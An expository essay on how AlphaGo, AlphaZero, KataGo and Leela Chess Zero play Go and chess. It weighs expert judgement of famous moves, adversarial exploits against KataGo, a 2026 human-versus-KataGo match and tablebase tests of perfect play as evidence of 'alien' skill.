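# Superhuman Game Play and Its Exploits as Evidence of Non-Human Skill

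## Background: the games, the programs and what a score is meant to show

Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) are two-player board games without dice or hidden cards, and computer programs now play all three better than any person. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but later considered it excellent. Yet programs built on the same principles can lose to very poor players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that wins more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, but loses to human amateurs. These results raise the question of what kind of ability a program has if it can beat champions with moves that experts misjudge and still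 lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

### The rules of Go

Most of the evidence comes from Go, and the British Go Association's *How to Play* covers all the rules needed here. The full-size board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, or point, and the stone never moves after that. Each player tries to surround empty points, which count as territory. The empty points next to a stone along the lines, not diagonally, are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner. A player who fills an enemy stone's last liberty captures that stone and takes it off the board.

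Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a connected string. They share their liberties, so they can only be captured together. Players call several nearby strings of one colour a group. Even a string of forty stones can be captured in one move if it has only one liberty left, and losing that many stones usually decides the game.

A group is safe if it has two "eyes", which are separate empty spaces inside it. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, one stone at a time, and the rules forbid placing a stone that has no liberties unless it captures something. A group that is cut off by safe enemy stones and cannot make two eyes is dead, even if it stays on the board until the end. Beginners learn this early. In the cyclic attack, the best-known way of beating KataGo, the program fails to detect in time that a large ring of its own stones is about to die.

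A weaker player may begin with up to nine extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Wang and colleagues believe that a professional with nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### How the programs choose a move

Go has too many possible continuations for anyone to work through them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. A program therefore has to consider only some of the legal moves and stop searching before the game ends. Chess programmers long managed this with hand-written rules for judging positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules that worked for Go, and programs had to learn the knowledge from games.

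Most of the programs relevant here follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero keeps its learned knowledge in a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network as $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the board position and $\theta$ is the parameters. The output $p$ gives a probability for each possible move, and $v$ estimates the result as a number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part of the network that produces $p$ is called the policy network, and the part that produces $v$ is called the value network. These were separate networks in AlphaGo, and the names are still used even though AlphaZero combines the two.

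The program then tests these first estimates by looking ahead, using Monte-Carlo tree search. Each pass of the search starts at the current position and follows one line of play, choosing a move for each side in turn, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once. For each move along the line, the program then uses this value to update the average of all the evaluations found beyond that move, and adds one to the count of passes through it. The program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines in this way before it makes a real move. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training. In a match, it plays the move with the most visits.

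Everything depends on which move each pass tries next. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, which closely follows AlphaZero's. The search picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

where $V(c)$ is the average evaluation so far, $P(c)$ is the policy network's probability, $N(c)$ is the move's own visit count and $\sum N$ is the count for all the candidate moves together. Take some invented numbers. After 100 passes, move A has a probability of 0.40, 60 visits and an average of 0.52. Move B has a probability of only 0.02, one visit and an average of 0.50. A comes to 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59 and B to 0.50 + 0.11 = 0.61, so the next pass goes to B, although the network rated it twenty times less likely. If B's average holds up, it will go on gathering visits and may overtake A. This is how a program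 can settle on a move that its own network at first thought improbable.

The same arithmetic can make the search miss a good move. If the policy network gives a move a probability of 0.0001 and the move remains unvisited, its bonus is about 0.001 after 100 passes and only 0.011 after 10,000. The search won't try that move unless the averages of the other moves fall.

Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that averaging suits a value network because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas traditional chess programs carry the largest single error to the root of the search tree. That seems right when the network overrates some positions and underrates others. But if it overrates a whole class of positions in the same way, the average over a thousand of them will be about as wrong as a single evaluation.

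Search adds a great deal of strength. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, using AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. The full program reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, which measures strength from game results. Without search, when it just played the move its network rated most probable, it reached 3,055.

### How self-play trains the network

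AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters, so its first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides of each game, using the search for every move, and for each position it keeps three things: the position itself, the share of visits that the search gave to each move ($\pi$), and the final result ($z$). Training then adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

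The first term grows when the predicted result is far from the real one. The second grows when the policy network gives a low probability to moves that the search visited often. The last keeps the parameters from growing too large. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, the network improves by imitating it, which makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero trained this way on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go.

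That formula doesn't reward a program for playing as people do, or for learning things in the same order. A "ladder" in Go, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, is one of the first things human beginners study. Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only much later in its training, although it had quickly learned a good deal that was more sophisticated.

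Self-play also determines which positions the network is trained on. The programs add some randomness to widen the range. KataGo's search, for instance, mixes three parts of the policy network's probabilities with one part of noise when it considers its next move. Wang and colleagues reason that self-play tends to expose any weakness that is easy to find, and that training then removes it. This reasoning is much weaker for positions that neither copy of the program would tend to play toward.

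### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo

AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its makers trained a policy network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, until it could predict 57 per cent of the expert moves in games it had not seen. They then improved the network through self-play, and trained a value network on the results of further self-play games. The search worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest in the AlphaGo paper that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. The version that played Lee Sedol used a similar method, so the program that chose move 37 had also learned from human games.

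In 2017, DeepMind stopped using human games as training data with AlphaGo Zero. Later that year, AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi. It started with only the rules of each game, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each. DeepMind never released AlphaGo or AlphaZero to the public, so outsiders have had to judge them largely by their published games.

KataGo is different because anyone can download, run and attack it. Its creator, David Wu, also trained it from random play through self-play alone, but gave it some help specific to Go. The network learns to predict the final score and who will own each point, as well as who will win, and its inputs include some hand-made features of the position. These and other changes cut the computation needed for training about fifty-fold compared with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's work. Wu needed 19 days on fewer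 than 30 graphics processors. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020 and have contributed more than 95 million training games, according to KataGo's training page. In April 2026 the project began generating games with a new and very strong network. "KataGo" therefore refers to a series of networks, more than 900 in the public run alone, and a weakness in one may not be present in the next.

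### What a score is meant to show

A match result is a kind of test score, and researchers in education and psychology have terms for discussing what test scores mean. The construct is the ability that the testers want to measure, such as skill at Go or an understanding of fractions. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that ability. It is a matter of degree and depends on how the score is interpreted. The same exam score may be good evidence that a pupil can do the exercises in chapter four but poor evidence that the pupil understands fractions. Response-process evidence is evidence about how the test-taker arrives at the answers.

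Suppose a teacher asks a class to simplify 16/64, 19/95 and 26/65. One pupil strikes out the digit that appears both above and below the line, such as the 6 in 16/64, and writes 1/4, 1/5 and 2/5. All three answers are correct, but the method is unreliable. For 13/39, it gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. Another pupil finds the common factor by repeated subtraction, a sound procedure that the teacher has never taught. Both pupils get full marks. The teacher can tell them apart by reading their working, which is response-process evidence, or by setting more questions chosen to test the suspect method.

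This worry applies to games too, even though winning is the whole object of Go, whereas a school test stands in for something else. A match record covers only certain opponents and the positions that arose against them. When people call a program a master of Go, they mean something wider, including how well it would play against opponents it has not met and in positions nobody has yet set up. That wider claim needs support, just as a claim about fractions does.

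### Alien skill and exploits

"Alien skill" here means real competence at a task, reached by strategies or internal processes unlike those of human experts. People have used the word "alien" for these programs since they appeared. The Kurzweil Library's *AlphaZero’s ‘alien’ superhuman-level program masters chess in 24 hours* (2017) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and a strong chess player, as saying that AlphaZero plays in "a third, almost alien, way", like neither a human nor a program.

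Some measurements support calling the programs' play "alien", but the word is best taken as a matter of degree. Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network design to predict the moves of human experts. This copy predicted human moves better than the self-taught program but lost to it, which led them to suggest that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". How different is harder to say. In chess, AlphaZero arrived by itself at the twelve most popular human openings, and the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied its games, found in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose" (quoted in Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*).

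An exploit is a way of winning that depends on a specific weakness of one opponent rather than on playing the game well. It is like the pupil's trick with the digits, which works on one test paper but not on the next.

A win alone is not enough to distinguish alien skill from an exploit, because both produce wins and both may look strange to an expert. An odd move that beats a champion may be strong against any reply, or it may have worked because this champion had never seen anything like it. Even winning 97 games in 100 is very good evidence only about that pairing of players, and little evidence about any other. Wang and colleagues faced this problem because an opponent that beats KataGo might simply be a better Go player. They therefore also tested the opponent against human amateurs, who beat it, although KataGo beats strong human players. A better Go player would have beaten the amateurs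 too, so the wins over KataGo must come from something peculiar to KataGo.

KataGo could be expected to have some weakness, since Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, perfect play is out of reach, and any imperfect player can be beaten. But an opponent can win while knowing very little Go, and that needs explaining. The exploit does not cancel the program's other results, because KataGo can be far stronger than any human in the positions that ordinary games produce and still be helpless in a few positions that almost never arise in them.

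## Match results and expert judgement

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four of the five games. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three extra one-minute periods. Few experts had expected this result. Lee predicted a landslide in his own favour, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer expected Lee to win, and Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal. They had little evidence except AlphaGo's 5–0 win over the European champion Fan Hui the previous October, and experts had found errors in AlphaGo's play in those games.

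A score of 4–1 is weak evidence by itself. In a match between two equal players, a given player has a 6 in 32 chance, or nearly one in five, of winning at least four of the five games. Later results removed the doubt. An improved AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in May 2017, and AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. The reliability of expert comments on particular moves is much less clear. The most famous of those moves came in the second game against Lee.

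### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in that game. After Lee placed a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, AlphaGo placed its next stone diagonally above it, on the fifth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone toward the edge but lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, where there is little territory to give away. Against a stone on the fourth line, it gives away more, and conventional teaching held that this was too much.

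Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move "very strange". His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee was out of the room when AlphaGo played it, and he spent 12 to 15 minutes on his reply after he returned, depending on the account. Fan Hui, a judge at the match, couldn't make sense of the move at first. By his own account he changed his mind within minutes, and he called it "not a human move".

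Lee resigned after 211 moves and said that AlphaGo had played "a nearly perfect game". Redmond came to describe the move as "creative" and "unique". Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, and writes that about a hundred moves afterwards the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

After the game, David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, reported that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move. The figure is often misquoted, but it was not the chance of winning or of the move turning out well. The estimate came from what AlphaGo had learned by imitating games between strong amateurs on the KGS server, so "a human player" roughly means a strong amateur. About 325 points were empty, and someone choosing among them at random would have picked the move about thirty times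 as often. The exact figure deserves little trust, because checking a probability that small would take tens of thousands of comparable positions. But it supports the commentators' impression that people hardly ever played this way.

A search like KataGo's gives little weight to a move with a probability of 0.0001, but the bonus for an unvisited move grows with the square root of the number of search passes. With KataGo's constant, the bonus for such a move reaches 0.11 after a million passes. AlphaGo ran on a large network of machines, so its search could plausibly get that far and try the move. Good evaluations could then lead it to choose the move.

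It is less clear whether move 37 won the game. Hassabis credits it with a victory that came 174 moves later. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game at the time, found the shoulder hit "rare and intriguing" but called Lee's reply "exquisite", and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. The moves he called "brilliant" were 151, 157 and 159. If he was right about the lead, move 37 can't have been decisive. He may have been wrong, because AlphaGo's own estimates strongly favoured it from about the middle of the game, when the commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. Lee also said he had never felt that he was leading. But AlphaGo's estimates don't show that move 37 gave it the advantage.

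Measuring what the move contributed would require comparing it with the best alternative. If it raised Black's chance of winning from 55 to 57 per cent, to use invented figures, evenly matched players would have to play nearly 10,000 games from the position after each move to detect the difference reliably, so the result of a single game can't show it. A stronger program such as KataGo can compare the two moves directly, and its evaluation doesn't depend on who won in 2016. But KataGo learned by much the same method as AlphaGo's successors and may share their errors. Its evaluation would also support the word "decisive" only if it rated the shoulder hit well above the ordinary moves, rather than merely playable.

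### Move 78

After the third game, An and his fellow commentator David Ormerod wrote that AlphaGo was "simply stronger than any known human Go player". AlphaGo lost the next day, and Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported Lee's only win of the match. Lee had taken territory along the edges and in the corners and let AlphaGo build up the centre, so that the result would depend on whether he could break in. By move 77, commentators had begun to think his position was lost. Lee then played a wedge, placing a stone between two of AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board.

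AlphaGo responded badly to Lee's move 78. At move 79 it still estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. From move 87 to move 101 it played a series of very bad moves. Lee was ahead by move 92, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180 because its developers had set it to do so when its estimate fell below 20 per cent. Gu Li, one of China's leading professionals, called move 78 a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all.

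Yet the wedge probably should have failed. Later analysis suggests that Black had a good answer, and Hassabis implied this on the day of the game when he said AlphaGo's mistake came at move 79. When Lee announced his retirement in 2019, he attributed the win to a bug in the program.

According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had also estimated the chance of a human playing move 78 at about 1 in 10,000. Ormerod's explanation was that this type of search neglects lines that look irrelevant, so it can miss an important one. That is a good explanation of why AlphaGo didn't foresee the wedge, but a weaker one of what followed, because once the stone was on the board, the search started from the new position and no longer had to discover the move. For AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning to stay high for another eight moves, the search must also have overlooked Lee's best continuations or misjudged the positions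 they led to. The same kind of search had found a move in the second game that AlphaGo's network rated as improbable for a human, but failed to handle such a move by Lee in the fourth.

### Judging a move by its result

Experts praised both moves in nearly the same terms, though one of them seems to have worked only because the opponent answered it wrongly. This fits a 1988 finding by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey that people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. They gave students descriptions of choices made under uncertainty, such as a surgeon's choice to operate on a man with a heart condition. Everyone read the same facts about the risks, but some read that the patient recovered and others that he died. The students rated the surgeon's thinking more highly when the patient recovered. Those who were asked said the outcome should not count, but it still affected their ratings.

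Go commentators in 2016 faced a harder version of this task. They already knew that AlphaGo was winning and that it maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. A move that gives away points for safety therefore looks like an error to someone who is counting territory. Move 167 of the second game looked like a blatant error and seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. An suggested that it might be better to regard such a move as "a declaration of victory".

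He may well have been right about move 167, but a commentator who reads every apparent mistake this way can no longer recognise a real one, and AlphaGo did make real ones. Its moves from 87 to 101 in the fourth game looked bad and were bad. In the fifth game it lost ground in the bottom right with moves 48 to 58, perhaps because it missed a sequence called the tombstone squeeze, which human players learn as a pattern. Hassabis called this a "bad mistake". AlphaGo recovered and won, so its winning record includes that mistake.

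Some of the expert evidence does not have this problem. Redmond and Garlock said that the shoulder hit surprised them before they knew how the game would end, and the policy network's estimate did not depend on the result either. Fan Hui also changed his mind early, but he was hardly a neutral judge, since he had advised DeepMind and had lost to AlphaGo himself. The evidence that move 37 was unlike human play is therefore fairly strong, while the claim that it was brilliant depends much more on opinions formed after the win. Professionals' choices in their own games are better evidence, because the players have something to lose, and many of them now use ideas that came from programs. Lee wrote in *8 years later* (2024) that students can learn far more from games played by AI.

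### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Chess offered a larger sample, since two programs can play each other a thousand times. AlphaZero played Stockfish, a free program that was among the strongest in the world and still evaluated positions with hand-written rules at the time. DeepMind reported one match in the December 2017 AlphaZero preprint and a longer one in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' paper in *Science* a year later.

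| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processor threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's memory for analysed positions | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |

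Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the terms of the first match. Stockfish has rules for spending more time on difficult moves, which were useless with a fixed minute per move. Its memory for positions it had already analysed was far too small for 64 threads. The match used a year-old version of Stockfish without an opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. Stockfish could have lost games because of any of these conditions, and nobody outside DeepMind could tell how many. AlphaZero had the white pieces in 25 of its 28 wins.

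The second match addressed most of these criticisms. Stockfish had a normal time limit, which it could divide among its moves, and 32 times as much memory as in the first match. DeepMind ran further matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against one with a strong opening book, and from set opening positions, and AlphaZero won them all. AlphaZero outscored Stockfish even with a tenth of its thinking time, and Stockfish began to score higher only when it had about 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. AlphaZero took 57 per cent of the points in the main match, down from 64 per cent in the first, which suggests that the critics were right to question the size of the first victory, but not which program was stronger.

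The hardware remained hard to compare. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and examined about 60 million. AlphaZero clearly made better use of each position, but it is uncertain whether it made better use of each unit of computing, because evaluating a position with a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's rules. The match also tested AlphaZero only against the Stockfish of its day, and Hassabis writes that it beat the best chess programs "at the time". Stockfish adopted a neural network of its own in 2020 and became much stronger.

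### AlphaZero's style in chess

The fullest study of how AlphaZero plays is *Game Changer* (2019), for which the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan examined more than two thousand of its games. One of their themes is that AlphaZero often pushes its rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board, toward the enemy king. If the pawn reaches the sixth rank, it controls a square next to the king's usual shelter, and it may stay there for many moves before that matters. Sadler and Regan also describe sacrifices in which AlphaZero gives up a pawn or a piece without immediately winning material back. In return it gets more active pieces or a badly placed enemy king, an advantage that may last for most of the game.

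The difference from older programs may come from how they evaluate positions. Stockfish's rules gave every piece a value in points, so it would give up a piece only if its search or its other rules found enough to make up for the loss. AlphaZero's network estimates the result of the game directly from the whole position, without preset piece values. It can therefore take into account an advantage that needs thirty moves to appear, once it has learned that such positions tend to lead to wins.

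Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote an editorial to accompany the *Science* paper. He was delighted to find that AlphaZero preferred active pieces to extra material, in a style he thought much like his own. The conventional wisdom, he wrote, had been that machines would approach perfection through dry manoeuvring and many draws. He argued that AlphaZero's "style reflects the truth" because it had programmed itself, whereas other programs reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers.

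AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its habits show what worked against that opponent, which may not be what works best in chess. Its style was good enough to beat Stockfish overall in the longer match, but more than four in five games were draws. The published games are also a selective sample. The ten that DeepMind released with the 2017 preprint were all AlphaZero wins, and anthologies rarely include attacks that end in draws. Sadler and Regan had a much larger collection to work from, which helps. Even so, showing that a rook's pawn advance is strong would require counting the results of all the games in which AlphaZero tried it, including the uneventful ones.

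AlphaZero's chess looked strange compared with that of other programs, but Kasparov, one of the great human attacking players, was pleased to recognise his own style in it. His reaction also counts against calling AlphaZero's chess simply alien.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul and won the last two. Experts had again misjudged the outcome, this time by overestimating the machine. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), drawing on the Yonhap news agency, reported that people in the Go world had generally expected Shin to lose and would have called one win a success.

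Shin played Black and began each game with two handicap stones. KataGo, playing White, received only half a point as compensation for moving second, instead of the usual 7.5 or so. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *go lives*, estimates the whole advantage at about 18 points. Shin chose these terms himself. He told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, that games without a handicap were still too hard, and that people could barely hold out in them at their best.

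Shin had five hours per game and then one overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards, as IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reported. The rules also barred KataGo from searching while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo opened with a corner approach so unusual that, according to Morse, Shin thought it was an attempt to exploit him. Shin played too defensively, then overreached in the centre. A computer estimated his chance of winning at 99 per cent at the start, but the estimate began to fall after move 70 and was below 50 per cent by move 102. He resigned after 245 moves.

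Two days later he steered the game into the flying dagger, a huge standard corner sequence. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to create complications. Shin's estimated chance of winning stayed at 99 per cent until move 160, when he cut off some white stones in the centre. The cut increased his lead from six points to eight but complicated the position, so the estimate slipped to 98 per cent. It fell as low as 89 per cent during the fight that followed. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours, in 290 moves by most reports. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes this as the first win by any professional against KataGo in an official game.

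The third game, on 21 July, was much calmer. Shin avoided fighting, attacked at move 80 to turn his stones in the upper and central part of the board into territory, and then kept counting the score until the end. He won by 11.5 points in 221 moves (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

The figure of 99 per cent is a poor guide to what a human player can expect. Such estimates come from programs that learned from games between players of about equal strength. A strong program with an 18-point lead may almost never lose to another strong program, but professionals often lose with that lead. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90 per cent of its casual online games against professionals with the same handicap, at a minute per move. If Shin's chance had been 10 per cent in each game, he would have won two or more out of three less than 3 per cent of the time. With a 30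 per cent chance in each game, he would have done so more than one time in five. So he probably did better than professionals usually do, whether because of his own strength, his five hours of thinking time or the limits on KataGo, but three games are too few to show which.

Morse also calculates how much of his lead Shin lost in the last game. Shin began about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he gave up only seven points, roughly what White receives in an even game. Morse doesn't believe this makes Shin KataGo's equal, as it would if taken literally, and Shin's own opinion of even games supports Morse's view. A player who starts far ahead can simplify at every turn and never has to create winning chances, so the task differs from playing an even game. Morse also thinks Shin was the better calculator in all three games and KataGo the better judge of positions, but this is an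 expert opinion formed after Shin had won.

KataGo's settings probably helped Shin as well. KataGo has a mode for handicap games, which Morse says was trained by having a copy that searched many positions per move play a copy that searched few. The network learned aggressive moves that work against an opponent that searches less. According to Morse, the organisers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. This would fit Shin's remark, as reported in Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, that KataGo does not gamble on unlikely moves even when it is behind.

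Shin therefore took advantage of what he knew about his opponent, which raises the question of whether his wins were an exploit. None of the accounts of the match mentions the cyclic attack, which an amateur used to beat KataGo in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. Shin planned to keep the position simple, avoid fights and count carefully, as a good teacher would advise anyone who is ahead against a stronger player. This plan would also have helped him against FineArt or a human opponent.

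The corner sequence in the second game comes closer to a trick. Morse says that Shin had memorised the right answers from KataGo's own analysis, and he suggests that KataGo entered the sequence because it ought to have been too difficult for a weaker player. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his point about the handicap mode, since without that mode little would lead KataGo to choose moves that are hard for its opponent. Shin still needed correct moves to come out of the corner safely, and the game went on for another 237 moves. Morse expects the sponsors to hold the match again next year, perhaps with the handicap mode on and KataGo free to search during Shin's turns, which would help show how much the settings mattered.

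## Checks that need no human judge: perfect play and consistency tests

Experts judged AlphaGo's moves partly by who won, and a stronger program that checks them may share AlphaGo's errors. Researchers can avoid both problems in chess. Computers have worked out the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, so researchers can find a program's mistakes in these positions by looking up the answers. With more pieces, the answers are mostly unknown, but researchers can check whether the program gives different ratings to two positions that must have the same value.

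### Working backwards from checkmate

A tablebase is a computed table that gives the perfect result and best moves for every position with a given set of pieces. To build one for king and queen against king and rook, a program first lists every legal arrangement of the four pieces, with either side to move. It assigns 0 to every position where the defender is checkmated, then 1 to every position where the attacker can move to a 0, then 2 to every position where all the defender's legal moves lead to a 1. It continues this way until a round adds nothing new, as ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* describes. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for those endings first.

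Each mark is correct if the earlier marks are, and the first marks follow directly from the rules. In a position marked 3, for example, the attacker has a move after which every reply allows mate at once. Once the program has marked the wins for both sides, the remaining positions are draws, because each is either stalemate or lets the player to move reach another unmarked position. As with a computer-checked mathematical proof, nobody has to find the moves convincing.

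The table can still be wrong if the program has a bug or leaves something out. Lichess' *Op1* notes that ignoring promotions to pieces other than a queen would give some positions the wrong value. Many tables also leave out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

Size is the main limit on these tables. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and there are already about $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ legal positions with seven pieces and $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ with eight. Lichess, a free chess site, now offers a partial eight-piece table that takes up 63 tebibytes. It covers only 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players actually reach. Lichess doesn't expect a full eight-piece set any time soon.

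### Perfect moves that people can't explain

The longest forced wins are the clearest examples of perfect play that makes no sense to people. The record for six pieces is 262 moves, in the endgame of king, rook and knight against king and two knights. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives 549 moves for seven pieces and 584 for eight pieces without pawns. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky found the eight-piece record.

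Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist who has written about these records for decades, thinks a grandmaster understands the 262 moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. He took the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves in the 549-move win and asked whether anyone could put them in order. All five looked equally far from a win to him. If anything, Black's pieces seemed freer after 400 moves than after 200.

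John Nunn, a grandmaster and mathematician, wrote several books explaining tablebase endings. In a 2002 review of one of them, *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, Haworth says that Nunn comments on moves where the point can be worked out. Haworth still sees understandable themes in the endings, although the endings increasingly resemble "a combinatorial maze". He sets readers one position to solve and tells any who got close that they are "probably a computer". The position comes from a longest win, which takes White 122 moves.

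These are well-informed impressions, and neither man tested grandmasters systematically. Some of the strangeness also arises because a table that counts moves to mate always picks the quickest mate, even if a slower win would be much easier to follow. According to ChessBase, Bourzutschky prefers to count moves to the next capture, promotion or mate, because the usual count can be inflated. In the 549-move record, the real difficulty begins after only six moves, when White promotes a pawn to a knight.

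Still, the records show that a move can look aimless to an expert and be exactly right, and that expert theory can be wrong about results. Haworth lists several endings now known to be wins, including two bishops against a knight, which theorists had generally considered a draw. A tablebase is an extreme case of alien skill, since it plays perfectly and does nothing but look up a number. But it can't play from a position outside the table, whereas a program such as AlphaZero can play from any position and has to rely on what it learned.

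### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured how close Leela Chess Zero (Leela) comes to perfect play. Leela is a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaZero's method for chess and passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020. They tested it on positions from nine endings with three or four pieces, leaving out those in which every move leads to the same result. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that kept a win counted as correct even if it delayed the win.

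They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training, each with and without search. In the six four-piece endings together, 20.6 million positions, the shares of mistakes were:

| | Network alone | With 400 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, about one in 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endings. More than half of the mistakes were in the ending with one pawn on each side. These rates weight every legal position equally, including many that would not arise in sensible play, so they don't show how often Leela would make mistakes in actual games. Leela can also use tablebases during a game, in which case these errors would not affect its play.

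Search corrected the network wherever the win was short, and the remaining mistakes in queen against rook all came in positions where the result takes many moves to become clear. Without search, the strong network was also weak at the draws in this ending, which make up only 3.4 per cent of the positions. It got about 2 per cent of these draws wrong. More generally, it made more mistakes at depths where the tablebase contains few positions. This fits the idea that a network does badly in positions that were rare in its training, but Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

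A small search sometimes made Leela's choice worse. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability (0.356 against 0.348), but the value network rated the king move higher, so Leela played the king move with up to 1,600 visits and changed to the pawn move only at about 2,700. In another position, both networks rated the wrong move higher, and Leela needed about 12,000 visits to correct it. Averaging many evaluations didn't help until the search reached positions that the value network evaluated correctly.

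Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the comparison to Stockfish and to some five-piece endings. Their oddest result concerns king, queen and rook against king and pawn, where White can often just take the pawn. Without search, Stockfish threw away the win in only 0.26 per cent of the winning positions, but by their counts it did so about five times as often when White was attacking the pawn as when the pawn was safe. A human player would rarely miss such a capture. However, the researchers set Stockfish to a rating of 2,850, the highest setting of an option that normally weakens the program by making it sometimes choose inferior moves. If the option was active, it may have caused some of the errors.

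Simpler games can be checked from the first move. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In Connect Four, 78.5 per cent of the moves matched the solver's choice, and each of 60 games contained at least one mistake. These figures understate how well the program played, because a winning move counted as a mistake if a faster win was available.

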